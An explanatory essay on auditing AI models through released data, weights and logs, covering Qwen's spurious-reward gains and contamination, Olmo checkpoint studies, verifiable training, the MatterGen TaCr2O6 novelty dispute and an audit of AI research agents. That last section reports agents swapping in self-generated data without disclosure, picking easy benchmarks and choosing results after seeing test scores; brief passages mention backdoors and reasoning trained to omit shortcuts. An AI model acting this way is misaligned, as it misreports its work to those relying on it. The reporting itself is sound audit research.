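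Someone with only the final weights could catch the model taking a shortcut that its reasoning did not mention. They would not know that a misplaced penalty had trained the model to leave such shortcuts out, and they might conclude that its reasoning had never been reliable. The training criteria and a record of where each penalty applied would show the cause, and a developer could share both with an auditor without publishing the model.

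## Olmo and Qwen, with and without published training data

Qwen and Olmo are families of general language models that anyone can download and adapt. Ai2 has published the training data for its Olmo models, but Alibaba has not published the data for Qwen, the family on which Ai2 built DR Tulu. Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights. It also published the datasets, code and weights from each stage of training, which the paper *Olmo 3* calls the model flow. In 2025 a strange result in mathematics gave researchers a reason to examine Qwen's training data, but they couldn't because Alibaba had not published it.

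### Rewards at random

In June 2025, nine months after Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that they had trained the model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program normally gives each of the model's attempts a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Shao and colleagues also trained the model with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right.

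On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from a benchmark published in 2021, correct rewards raised the model's score by 29.1 percentage points and random rewards by 21.4. Training with random rewards often did not improve Meta's Llama 3 or OLMo 2, then the current Olmo generation.

If random rewards can add 21 points on Qwen, a 20-point gain on Qwen alone is no evidence that a new training method works. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on several model families and including a run with random rewards as a control.

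Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how far one update can move the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the limit is 20% of the token's current probability. A token at 50% can rise to 60% or fall to 40% before the algorithm pulls it back. A token at 85% would have to pass 102% before the algorithm pulled it down, which is impossible, so the algorithm can only correct it upwards. Random rewards would therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to write its solutions as Python code, without running it, and these solutions are more often right. It did so in 65% of its answers before training with random rewards and in over 90% afterwards.

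### The contamination test

A month later Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. They could not search its training data, so they gave the model the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. In one case the general model Qwen2.5-7B needed even less. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", it produced the rest of the question word for word and then the correct answer, 7. Llama produced a different question about divisors.

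| Test | Problems | Rest of problem reproduced exactly by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | By Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. It could recite none of the problems in AIME 2025 or the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, both of which appeared after its release. These results are very strong evidence of contamination, because no model could use mathematical skill to guess the exact wording of half the MATH-500 problems.

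To test whether contamination caused the gain, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, made of chains of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems. Correct rewards improved it steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-step problems and no reliable gains on the ten-step ones, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that the random rewards had only helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

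The second experiment is weaker than the first because its problems differ from MATH-500 in more than being new. Their answers are often long decimals, which the model almost never gets exactly right, so Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for near misses when training with correct rewards. If random rewards only help on tasks that a model can already do fairly well, they would fail on these problems whether or not Qwen had memorised MATH-500.

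Later work has both supported and complicated the contamination account. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in the newer Qwen3-8B and none in Llama or Olmo. It selected MATH-500 and MinervaMath for close study because Qwen's scores on them changed most after training with uninformative rewards. But Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen could complete almost none of the MinervaMath problems. Either Qwen had learned those problems in a form it could not recite, or something other than memorised questions changed its MinervaMath score.

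### Rival explanations

Part of the measured gain may come from starting scores that were too low. Chat models expect a question in a fixed layout, but Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen models did much worse in the official layout than with the plain question. The comparison with the better starting score showed that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement came from adapting to the layout. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar problem with several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing the papers' starting scores with those in official releases and standardised tests. Checking this requires only the weights and the evaluation settings, but low starting scores cannot explain why Llama gained so little from the same training.

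Another account holds that uninformative rewards work wherever the model is already suited to the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested such rewards on Llama with logic puzzles and other tasks, and they helped on only two, Operation and Counterfactual. Llama almost never wrote code on either task, before or after training, so a habit of solving problems in code cannot explain those gains.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything. They argue that the model's initial accuracy matters instead, because a strong model produces few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. They report gains in Llama and QwQ as well as Qwen-Math, and conclude that contamination cannot be the only explanation. The Llama result supports this conclusion better than the QwQ result, which is weak evidence because Alibaba's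 Qwen team made both QwQ and Qwen-Math and has published the training data for neither.

The experiments that most changed our understanding used Olmo. Ai2 had published weights saved throughout the training of OLMo 2. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took the 7-billion-weight model at many of these points and trained each version separately with correct and random rewards, using school-style arithmetic questions they had generated themselves.

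Near the start of pretraining, the long first stage on mostly web text, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of that stage, correct rewards raised the score by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. Ai2 then moved to mid-training, a shorter stage on selected, more task-focused data. After only 5 billion tokens of it, random rewards raised the average score by 26.8 points from 13.5%. Four of the eight runs accounted for the gain, finishing between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect was unstable across twelve mid-training checkpoints. The average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints.

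The 2025 finding that Qwen improved and Olmo did not depended partly on which version of Olmo researchers tested and on which problems. Memorisation cannot explain Olmo's gains, because the test problems did not exist when Ai2 trained it. Olmo may have seen very similar problems in mid-training, which others can check because Ai2 has published the mid-training data.

Mao and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' explanation. They recorded a set of attempts, assigned random rewards to them once, and trained two versions of OLMo 2 on the same attempts and rewards. One version was from the end of pretraining and the other was from mid-training. When the attempts came from the pretraining version, it gained 0.6 points and the mid-training version gained 4.5. When they came from the mid-training version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. Both versions learned from the same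 number of accidentally rewarded wrong answers, so that number cannot explain why their gains differed.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the problems with meaningless strings of tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, training with random rewards raised the best run's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training seems to strengthen a way of working that the model had already learned and that the instruction triggers. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this could be superficial, such as a better way of choosing which words to output.

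*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, describes the question as still open as of October 2026 because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The review also notes that Qwen's gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. This is consistent with contamination, but AIME problems are also harder than most of MATH-500.

### What Qwen's corpus would have settled

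An auditor with the corpus could have searched it for the 500 problems, counted the copies, and noted which ones came with a solution. The auditor could also have measured how much mathematics in Python the corpus contained, which bears on the explanation by Shao and colleagues. The truncation test is a good but incomplete substitute for searching for the problems, since it misses those that the model learned from but cannot recite.

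Proving that those problems caused the gain would still require retraining the model without them. An outsider with enough computing power could do this with Olmo, but only Alibaba could do it with Qwen.

Alibaba could have answered the first question without publishing its training data. It could have run the search itself and published the counts, or let a trusted outsider submit the 500 problems to a search tool. Either option would have revealed far less than releasing the corpus, though with the first, readers would have had to take Alibaba's word for the result.

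Ai2 used the episode to argue for its own approach. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), points out that researchers had been comparing reinforcement-learning methods on models with hidden training data, where contamination can make random rewards look as good as true ones. Ai2 therefore released Dolci RL-Zero, a training set for use with the Olmo 3 base model, along with the reinforcement-learning code. Researchers can now compare methods on mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, and check whether the base model's training data contains their test questions.

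### What outsiders found in Olmo

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (July 2026) lists several outside studies of Ai2's models and states that all of them required a fully open model. Ai2 has an interest in that conclusion, and the studies support it to different degrees.

The study of clinical bias needed the least released material. Five researchers at Northeastern University wanted to find where a language model represents a patient's gender and race, and how those signals affect what the model writes about the patient. Ai2's *Clinical NLP using Olmo* (2025) quotes one of them, Byron Wallace, calling truly open models such as Olmo "indispensable". The researchers needed the weights to examine the model's internal activity while it processed a clinical text, and Qwen's weights would have allowed the same kind of study. They would need the training corpus only to find out whether the model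 learned an association from particular documents. A hospital could audit a closed model in this way through an interface that let it see the model's internal activity, change it and observe the effect.

Another study on the list examined whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff, the date at which its information is supposed to end, matches the information it relies on. The two can differ because a corpus collected up to December may consist mostly of older copies of the same pages, and a model trained on it would give old answers about subjects that changed during the year. Someone with black-box access can detect this by asking questions about specific dates. To explain it, they need the corpus and a record of where each document came from and when. This record, called provenance, is among the items that Ai2 lists for these studies. The mismatch matters for a literature assistant because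 a user may assume that its answers reflect everything published before the stated date.

Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and intermediate weights to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can make a model appear to have progressed more than it has. A search for exact wording cannot find this form of contamination. For example, a test might ask how long two pipes take to fill a tank, while the corpus contains the same calculation about two printers and a stack of paper. The truncation test that detected contamination in Qwen would also miss this, because the model has never seen the wording it would have to complete. The researchers needed the corpus to find the copies, and the intermediate weights let them compare the model at different points in training.

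The study of drug names is the most relevant to science. Many drug names contain a part that indicates the drug's class, such as -pril, -olol or -azoline, so a model can guess what the drug does without knowing anything else about it. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented drugs by attaching real endings to meaningless stems, as in "wugcillin". Language models reasoned confidently about these drugs and produced plausible clinical content.

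The researchers then looked for the same shortcut with real drugs in Olmo 3. Ai2 reports that the model showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51 to 59% of the drugs tested, and that its answers for another 12 to 18% seemed to come from the name. It may have relied on facts about the drug itself for at most 37%. An ordinary test could easily miss this, because drugs whose names share an ending usually belong to the same class, so guesses from the name are often right. The guesses become dangerous when a drug differs from the rest of its class, for instance in its side effects or interactions with other medicines.

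Anyone could have noticed a chatbot describing wugcillin, but the researchers needed the training data to trace the shortcut to its origin. They did this with infini-gram, Ai2's search engine for very large collections of text. The paper appeared in June 2026, seven months after Olmo 3. A developer could let researchers search an unpublished corpus with a similar tool, and that would probably have been enough for this study.

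### Whether the published data are the data used

All these findings depend on Ai2 having trained Olmo on the data it published. There is no particular reason to doubt that it did, but an outsider cannot prove it, even by repeating the whole training run.

The obstacle is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after almost every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101. Training involves an enormous number of such sums, and different chips carry them out in different orders. An auditor who followed Ai2's recipe exactly would end up with slightly different weights and could not tell whether rounding or undisclosed data had caused the difference.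 Undisclosed data matters because a few documents can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

The company Gensyn has trained a small model that avoids the problem. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a training run of which anyone can repeat any step and get exactly the same numbers, down to the last bit, on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip or an Apple computer. Gensyn achieved this by removing every choice that normally depends on the hardware:

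- Its software, RepOps, performs each sum in a fixed order and rounds in the same places on every machine. It also treats numbers very close to zero as zero, because Apple's chips do.
- Each random number depends only on a starting value and its position in the sequence, and not on how many processors share the work.
- The training text forms a single fixed sequence, so a lone computer processes the same passages in the same order as the original cluster of 48 chips.

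At each training step, the software computed a hash, a short code that changes if any of the numbers it summarises changes. Gensyn published these hashes with the training data, the code and the weights from every hundredth step. An auditor can rerun a step on one machine, doing in sequence what the 48 chips did at the same time, and compare the hashes. A match proves that the step used the declared data and recipe.

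The run took 80,957 steps and kept 48 NVIDIA H100 chips busy for 27.8 days, so a single H100 working at the same speed would need more than three and a half years to repeat and check all of it. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers check different steps until they have covered the whole run. Until then, the guarantee covers only the steps that someone has checked. A developer could slip in a few documents using only a few steps, and random checks would probably miss them.

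The method also made training on the full cluster about five times slower than with standard software, even though Gensyn used low-precision arithmetic to save time. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of the 4 trillion used for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size. OPEN-1B averages 50.1 on a standard set of ten tests, against 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B. With about 1.6 billion weights, it is far too small to stand in for the models behind current scientific assistants. Nobody has yet shown that the method is affordable for those models.

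RepOps is proprietary, which conflicts with the project's aim of removing the need to trust the developer. The name "fully auditable" may also suggest more than the method proves. The method can show that a model was trained on the declared data, but someone still has to search those data for test questions, retracted papers and biased text. For most scientific users, that search is likely to reveal more than verifying the training computation. The proof would matter most when a developer has a motive to conceal something, for example when it claims to have left dangerous biology out of a training set.

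### How common full release is

Few developers publish enough for any of this. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), updated in September, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. However, the ten points Mozilla prints as the definition come from the Initiative's older definition for ordinary software, and none mentions training data. The sixteen also do not cover every release, and Mozilla's own introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code. The count does describe the models people use most. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

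The European Open Source AI Index covers many more models, including obscure ones, and gives a better idea of the range. It assesses weights, training code, documentation and licences, as well as the data used to train the base model and, separately, the data used to turn it into a finished product. In its list of 27 August 2026, which seems to run from the most open to the least, Olmo is fourth and Qwen is sixth from the end. Tülu is nearly thirty places below Olmo. Ai2 released both, but it built Tülu on Meta's Llama 3.1 and could not publish Meta's training corpus.

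The largest new public project, the Genesis Open Models Initiative, aims to release open-weight models for materials research, fusion, biology and other sciences. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched it on 7 August 2026. The American company Arcee is developing the first model, Genesis-Science-1. According to Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company has secured the computing power and will do the training.

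The announcement appeals to open science and reproducibility, and calls for the models that organisations contribute to have "transparent provenance". The U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* promises the weights, a technical report, and public "workbench and demonstration artifacts", but does not list the training data among the things to be released. A workbench is a reconstructed research task, with the code, data, tools, logs and half-finished results that a scientist would have had. Laboratories, universities and companies are supplying much of the specialised material, and the Department's rules let each contributor specify how others may handle what it supplies, so some of it may have to stay private regardless of the Department's preference.

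The public workbenches may let outsiders repeat some of Genesis-Science-1's tasks. But if the model does surprisingly well on a materials science test, they will have to infer from its behaviour whether it had seen the questions, as Wu and colleagues did with Qwen. The Department could reduce this problem without publishing any contributor's files by offering a search tool, or by listing the datasets and the tests it had checked them against. The project also collects scoring rubrics and test questions that it keeps out of training, and it could publish the rubrics after training, as Ai2 did for DR Tulu.

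### Who pays for full release

It is unclear who will pay for models as open as Olmo. A company that sells access to a model gains little by publishing its training data and could help its competitors a lot. The developers that do publish everything depend largely on charitable or public money, and the work is expensive. When Ai2 improved one version of Olmo 3 in December 2025, the extra reinforcement learning alone used 224 chips for 21 days.

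In a July 2026 article, Ai2 warned that universities, non-profit institutes and smaller laboratories rely on open models and data because they cannot reproduce them from scratch. It argued that the next phase of American policy would help determine whether these institutions can keep taking part in advanced AI development, and noted that American researchers increasingly depend on capable open models from abroad. Ai2 is arguing for its own kind of work, but the Genesis project lends its concern some support, because it shows that a government can spend heavily on open models for science without funding one whose training data outsiders can search.

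Auditors can keep costs down by studying smaller models. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights and the same design and training recipe. It published the code, the training logs and the weights saved during training, so a university group can follow how an ability or a fault develops without having to rent a large cluster. The group would still have to test whether the fault also appears in the much larger models that scientists use, and for most of those it will have only the weights or a web page.

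## MatterGen and the material already in its training data

MatterGen is a Microsoft model that designs crystals. Microsoft published its training data, so outsiders could check whether a surprising result was already in the data, which nobody outside Alibaba could do for Qwen. Microsoft's collaborators made one of MatterGen's designs in a laboratory to show that the model worked. A chemist later found that the material was a close variant of a compound first described in 1971.

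### How MatterGen designs a crystal

A crystal consists of a small box of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in every direction. Chemists describe it by giving each atom's element and position in the box, along with the box's size and shape. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) presents MatterGen, a model trained on known and predicted crystals whose details had been gradually scrambled into noise. MatterGen learned to reverse the scrambling. To design a crystal, it starts from a random box and removes the noise step by step, much as an image generator turns random pixels into a picture.

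MatterGen was trained on 607,683 crystals with up to 20 atoms in the unit cell, all calculated to be stable or nearly stable. They came from two public databases, the Materials Project and Alexandria, and many have been predicted but never made. Fine-tuning then lets a user ask for a material with a chosen property, such as a certain bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. The developers had only 5,000 labelled examples for bulk modulus.

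The paper appeared in *Nature* on 16 January 2025. In *MatterGen*, the announcement published with it, Microsoft said it had released the source code under a permissive licence, together with the training and fine-tuning data. The weights are public too. The developers also released files for the crystals shown in the paper. For the one crystal they made, they released the X-ray measurements, the file recording how they fitted them, and the stiffness measurements. The main gap was data from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a commercial collection of crystals known from experiments. The developers gave only identifiers for the ICSD crystals in their test set, so a reader needs a licence to see the structures.

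### Earlier disputes over novelty

Chemists had already challenged two well-known projects over what counts as new. In November 2023 Google DeepMind published GNoME, a model whose output included 384,870 compositions predicted to be stable. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and, according to The Stack, found that a large fraction of the compositions had structures already in the ICSD. They also objected to the word "material", which they thought should mean a compound with some useful function. Cheetham told 404 Media that most of the predictions they had checked might be credible but were simple derivatives of known compounds. DeepMind stood by its work.

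In the same month, A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the published X-ray results and concluded that none of the compounds was new. *Nature* has since corrected the A-Lab paper. In both disputes, the critics needed only the published outputs and a good knowledge of crystals.

Much of the A-Lab dispute was about disorder. Many real crystals are disordered, meaning that two metals share one set of positions and their atoms are distributed among those positions at random. The arrangement is like a floor with equal numbers of black and white square tiles laid at random on a regular grid, whereas on a checkerboard floor a tile's position determines its colour.

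The standard method of calculating a crystal's energy requires a definite atom in every position. Researchers therefore replace a random arrangement of atoms with a small regular pattern, such as a checkerboard or stripes. Software that compares crystals position by position may count the checkerboard, the stripes and the random arrangement as three different crystals, even though a chemist who heated the ingredients would get only the random one.

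### How the developers checked that a crystal was new

MatterGen's developers at first counted a crystal as new if it was missing from their reference dataset. One of *Nature*'s referees cited the A-Lab dispute and called this definition "certainly not enough", according to the *Peer Review File* published with the paper. In response, the developers added 117,652 disordered crystals from the ICSD to their 850,384 ordered ones. They also wrote new matching software, which treats two elements as interchangeable if their atoms are similar in size and attract electrons about equally strongly. In one experiment on magnets, the change reduced the number of candidates that counted as stable, distinct and new from 248 to 59.

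However, the new software compared two ordered crystals only if they had the same chemical formula. It compared an ordered crystal with a disordered one only if the proportions of the elements agreed to within 10%. The developers chose to treat a different mix of the same interchangeable elements as a different material, but acknowledged that whether it is one was an open question.

For the laboratory test, MatterGen generated 32,768 candidates with four target values for the bulk modulus. The researchers discarded those that contained no oxygen, seemed unstable or matched a known crystal, leaving 75. Experts picked four of these, and a team in Shenzhen succeeded in making one, TaCr2O6, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. The product was disordered, with the two metals sharing the same positions.

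The target for TaCr2O6 was 200 gigapascals, and the paper's abstract reports a measured value within 20% of it. That comparison uses the highest of four measurements, 169. The average was 158, 21% below the target. The developers preferred the highest value because the sample was a pressed powder that probably contained gaps, which would lower the readings.

One of the three failed candidates, Cr2MoO6, showed that the reference dataset was incomplete. A referee pointed out that chemists had already made the compound at high pressure in the 1970s. The software had classed it as new because the ICSD did not list it. The same referee questioned whether the metals in TaCr2O6 could have the charges its formula required, but did not identify it as a variant of a known compound.

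### The match with a compound from 1971

*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) first compares TaCr2O6 with older tantalum–chromium oxides. In the disordered form of TaCr2O6, tantalum fills a third of the metal positions and chromium fills two-thirds. In the compound from 1971, usually written TaCrO4, each metal fills half. Both compounds have the structure of rutile, a common titanium mineral, and differ only in the proportions of the two metals.

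The published drawings made the match hard to see. Six oxygen atoms surround each metal atom in a slightly stretched shape, and the stretch points left in one drawing and right in the other. Rotating one crystal by 90 degrees aligns the two.

The coordinates also looked different because the two papers had listed different oxygen atoms. Each box contains four, but researchers need to list only one because symmetry gives the positions of the rest. Zeni and colleagues had listed one at (0.197, 0.197, 0.5), in fractions of the box's edges. The older structure, which another group had worked out in 1972, has one at (0.295, 0.705, 0) after the rotation. When Juelsholt wrote out all four positions for the older structure, one was at (0.205, 0.205, 0.5). The remaining difference of 0.008 was smaller than the uncertainty of the measurement. The boxes themselves differed by 0.6% in height and less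 than 0.1% in width.

Juelsholt then searched the released data. The older, disordered compound was entry 956681 in the reference dataset, which MatterGen's developers used to test for novelty. MatterGen had also trained on three ordered versions of TaCrO4, which use regular atomic patterns to approximate the compound's random arrangement.

Juelsholt attributes the missed match partly to MatterGen's difficulty recognising the same crystal when it is described with different unit cells. The limits on composition seem a likelier explanation. Going from one-third tantalum to one-half is a 50% increase, and the software allowed only 10%, so it probably never compared the two structures. It would also have skipped the three ordered versions, because their formula was different. Anyone can test this explanation by running the released software with a looser limit.

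The search also turned up an error in the Materials Project. The database lists a rutile tantalum chromium oxide with tantalum in two-thirds of the metal positions as experimentally verified, but the rutile structure distorts once tantalum fills more than 65% of them. Other models train on the same database and may learn the same error.

### Refitting the X-ray data

Chemists identify a powder by aiming X-rays at it and recording the angles and strengths of the reflected peaks. They then adjust a model of the crystal until its calculated peaks match the measured ones, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. The developers had released their measurements and refinement file, so Juelsholt could repeat the refinement. The table compares the results.

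| | Zeni and colleagues | Juelsholt |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit relative to measurement noise (χ², ideally 1) | 3.596 | 1.508 |
| Share of metal positions filled by tantalum | 33% | 43% |
| Chromium oxide impurity, by weight | 2% | 10% |
| Atomic displacement | 0 | Above 0 |

Juelsholt's fit also had a weighted misfit of 10.3% over the whole pattern and a misfit of 1.6% in the strengths of the compound's own peaks. He describes this as good agreement.

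The zeros in the last row are physically impossible because atoms vibrate. The displacement values describe how far atoms stray from their average positions, so a zero means that they do not move. Vibration and composition both affect the strengths of the peaks, so a wrong value for one can distort the other. Juelsholt concludes that the zeros led to the wrong composition. The developers' account of the fit suggests another possibility, that they set the proportions at one-third and two-thirds to match the predicted formula, in which case the fit did not measure the composition.

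Juelsholt's corrected formula is Ta0.43Cr0.57O2, with an uncertainty of 0.02 in each proportion. This formula is chemically plausible because the chromium left over as an impurity would make the main compound richer in tantalum. The sample is therefore closer in composition to the 1971 compound, which has equal parts tantalum and chromium, than to MatterGen's prediction.

The lower misfit is weaker evidence than it looks because Juelsholt's model included an extra correction for the instrument. Without such a correction, the displacement values were unreasonably large or small, or even negative. The developers had not described their instrument in enough detail for him to know whether he had chosen the right correction, and he accepts that his composition could also be wrong. To test the composition, he repeated the fit with the displacement fixed at several values. Even when the displacement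 was about a tenth of his best estimate, tantalum filled 41% of the metal positions. He recommends remeasuring the sample on a well-documented instrument.

After the referee questioned the charges, the developers analysed the sample by another X-ray method and found chromium in two charge states, as their formula, TaCr2O6, requires. But Juelsholt's composition would also contain both states, in different proportions, so this does not show which formula is right.

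### What the audit needed

Juelsholt, who works at Humboldt University in Berlin and a Max Planck institute, had the refinement file by 24 March 2025, about ten weeks after its release. He presented the finding on 21 November 2025 in a talk listed in the University of Liverpool's *MIF Series*. The journal *Materials Horizons* published the audit on 20 April 2026, fifteen months after the release.

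He could show the resemblance to the older compound from the published crystal structure and a database of known crystals, without MatterGen's weights. A free database lists that compound, so the ICSD licence was unnecessary too. To show that the compound was in MatterGen's data, he needed the reference and training datasets, though a searchable list of formulas and identifiers would have led him to the same entries. Only the corrected composition required the laboratory files. Microsoft could have published the structure, the datasets and the laboratory files while keeping the model private.

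Every step also required specialist knowledge. A programmer with the same files could have searched for TaCr2O6, found no earlier entry and concluded that it was new. Juelsholt knew that tantalum and chromium can mix in many proportions without changing the structure, so he looked for neighbouring formulas. He also knew that a displacement of zero was impossible.

The developers gave *Nature*'s referees confidential access to the code, datasets and structure files before publication, but none of the referees' reports mentions the 1971 compound. One referee wrote that they had not tested the code, and another that they had not installed or run it. A journal or a company could have hired a crystallographer to check the sample, and that person might well have found the problem. Publication removed the need to work out in advance which specialist to ask.

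### What counts as a new material

The audit covers one prominent example and does not show how often MatterGen repeats known compounds. Among MatterGen's other published predictions, the only previously reported compounds Juelsholt could identify were some disordered iron-based oxides. The developers had already acknowledged that these predictions were probably ordered versions of disordered crystals. To measure how often MatterGen repeats known compounds, researchers would need to generate a large random sample and have crystallographers check it. This would require access to the weights, or at least an interface that let them generate as many crystals as they wanted.

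Zeni and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and Juelsholt did not contact them before publication. They have a reasonable defence under their own definition, because they had said they would count a different mix as a different material, and Juelsholt agrees that nobody had reported the exact composition of TaCr2O6 before. They also told the referees that the synthesis was only a proof of concept and that they did not claim the material was useful. But their defence works better for the prediction than for the laboratory result, because the sample's composition seems to have differed from the predicted one.

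Juelsholt replies that metals which mix freely can produce an almost endless series of "new" compositions, most of them of no interest. He would count one as a significant discovery if nobody had explored that combination or range before, or if its exact proportions improved a useful property. He thinks TaCr2O6 meets neither condition. Chemists already knew this family of oxides, and the compound with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium has a reported bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals, which is closer to the target than the 169 measured for MatterGen's material.

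He also argues that a model able to predict stiffness should have proposed the half-and-half compound first. This criticism is unfair because the developers discarded every candidate that matched a known crystal. MatterGen could have proposed that compound many times, and it still would not have reached the laboratory.

An undated Microsoft page, still online after the audit appeared, calls TaCr2O6 "a novel material". Developers can avoid such disputes by stating what is already known about a candidate. In October 2026, Vals AI's *Two Room-Temperature Antiferromagnetic Semiconductor Candidates* presented two possible magnets for computer memory, found by a team of AI agents. Its opening summary describes one as a new compound and the other as a material first made in 1999. The company shared the calculations and code, so outsiders can check the predictions for both.

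## AI research agents whose code and logs were opened

Juelsholt could correct the composition of MatterGen's crystal because Microsoft had released the laboratory measurements. An AI research agent runs its experiments on a computer, so the equivalent record is the code it wrote and the log of its run.

The best-known agent of this kind is The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI and several universities. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system proposes an idea in machine learning, writes code to test it, runs the experiments, analyses and plots the results, writes the paper and then reviews it. Its second version wrote what Sakana AI calls the first fully AI-generated paper to pass rigorous human peer review. The paper was submitted to a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference, along with two others that did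 not pass.

The AI Scientist v2 explores a branching tree of experiments, and a language model picks which branch to develop or report. The finished paper follows one path through this tree, so readers can't see how many branches the agent abandoned or whether it shrank a dataset to save time. Human researchers also leave things out, but they have reputations to lose and colleagues can question them.

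### Four tests of two agents

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested The AI Scientist v2 and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory, for four faults. The audit appeared in September 2025, the same year as both systems. They invented a task that no model could have seen, to rule out contamination. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". The agents had to develop a method that learns the rule from examples.

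Luo and colleagues tested whether the agents would choose easy benchmarks. They offered 20 versions of the task, ranging from very easy to very hard, under random names and in a new order each time, and asked the agents to choose four. They also gave the best previous score on each version, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty. In 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, which a random choice of four would do about once in 4,845 runs. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy versions when it could see the previous scores, with 47.1% of its choices coming from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18.0% when the scores were hidden.

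To detect leaks of test data, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the true rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the agent had used the test answers. The researchers found no sign that The AI Scientist v2 or Agent Laboratory had done so. The AI Scientist v2 did score above the expected maximum in five of its 20 runs, three times with a perfect score, because it had often replaced the supplied data with a small sample or with data it had generated itself. Agent Laboratory used a subset of the data in one run and invented data in another, and neither paper mentioned it. Some of The AI Scientist v2's papers also failed to disclose the replacement, so a reader would have seen an excellent score on a benchmark that the agent had not properly used.

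Luo and colleagues tested for misuse of metrics by giving agents two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to items with many different shapes, and the other to items with many different colours. For example, if three items contain one, two and four different shapes and a method gets only the last one right, its shape-weighted accuracy is 4 ÷ (1 + 2 + 4), or 57%. The researchers then mislabelled some of the most complex test items so that one measure gave a higher score than the other, and recorded which one each agent reported.

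Which measures Agent Laboratory reported depended mainly on their order in the instructions. When the shape measure came first, the agent reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the colour measure would have made the results look better. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 others it reported neither and used substitutes such as training loss. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but a reader who saw only one measure would not know the choice was arbitrary.

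The most serious fault was selecting results after seeing the test scores. Suppose an agent tries ten methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on a test of 100 questions. The best will typically score about 77% by luck, and a paper that reports only that score will show a gain that doesn't exist. Researchers avoid this by choosing a method on separate validation data and using the test data once, at the end.

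Luo and colleagues took 20 projects, each with five candidate experiments ranked in the same order by training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and reran each agent's selection step. The AI Scientist v2 picked the originally top-ranked candidate 82.0% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% after it. It never picked the originally bottom-ranked candidate before the reversal, but picked it 49.0% of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, with the originally top-ranked candidate's share falling from 78.5% to 43.5%.

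The experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but the reversed scores were artificial. A method that does well in validation and badly on the test looks broken, and a careful human might reject it too. The experiment also doesn't measure how much the bias inflates results in an ordinary paper.

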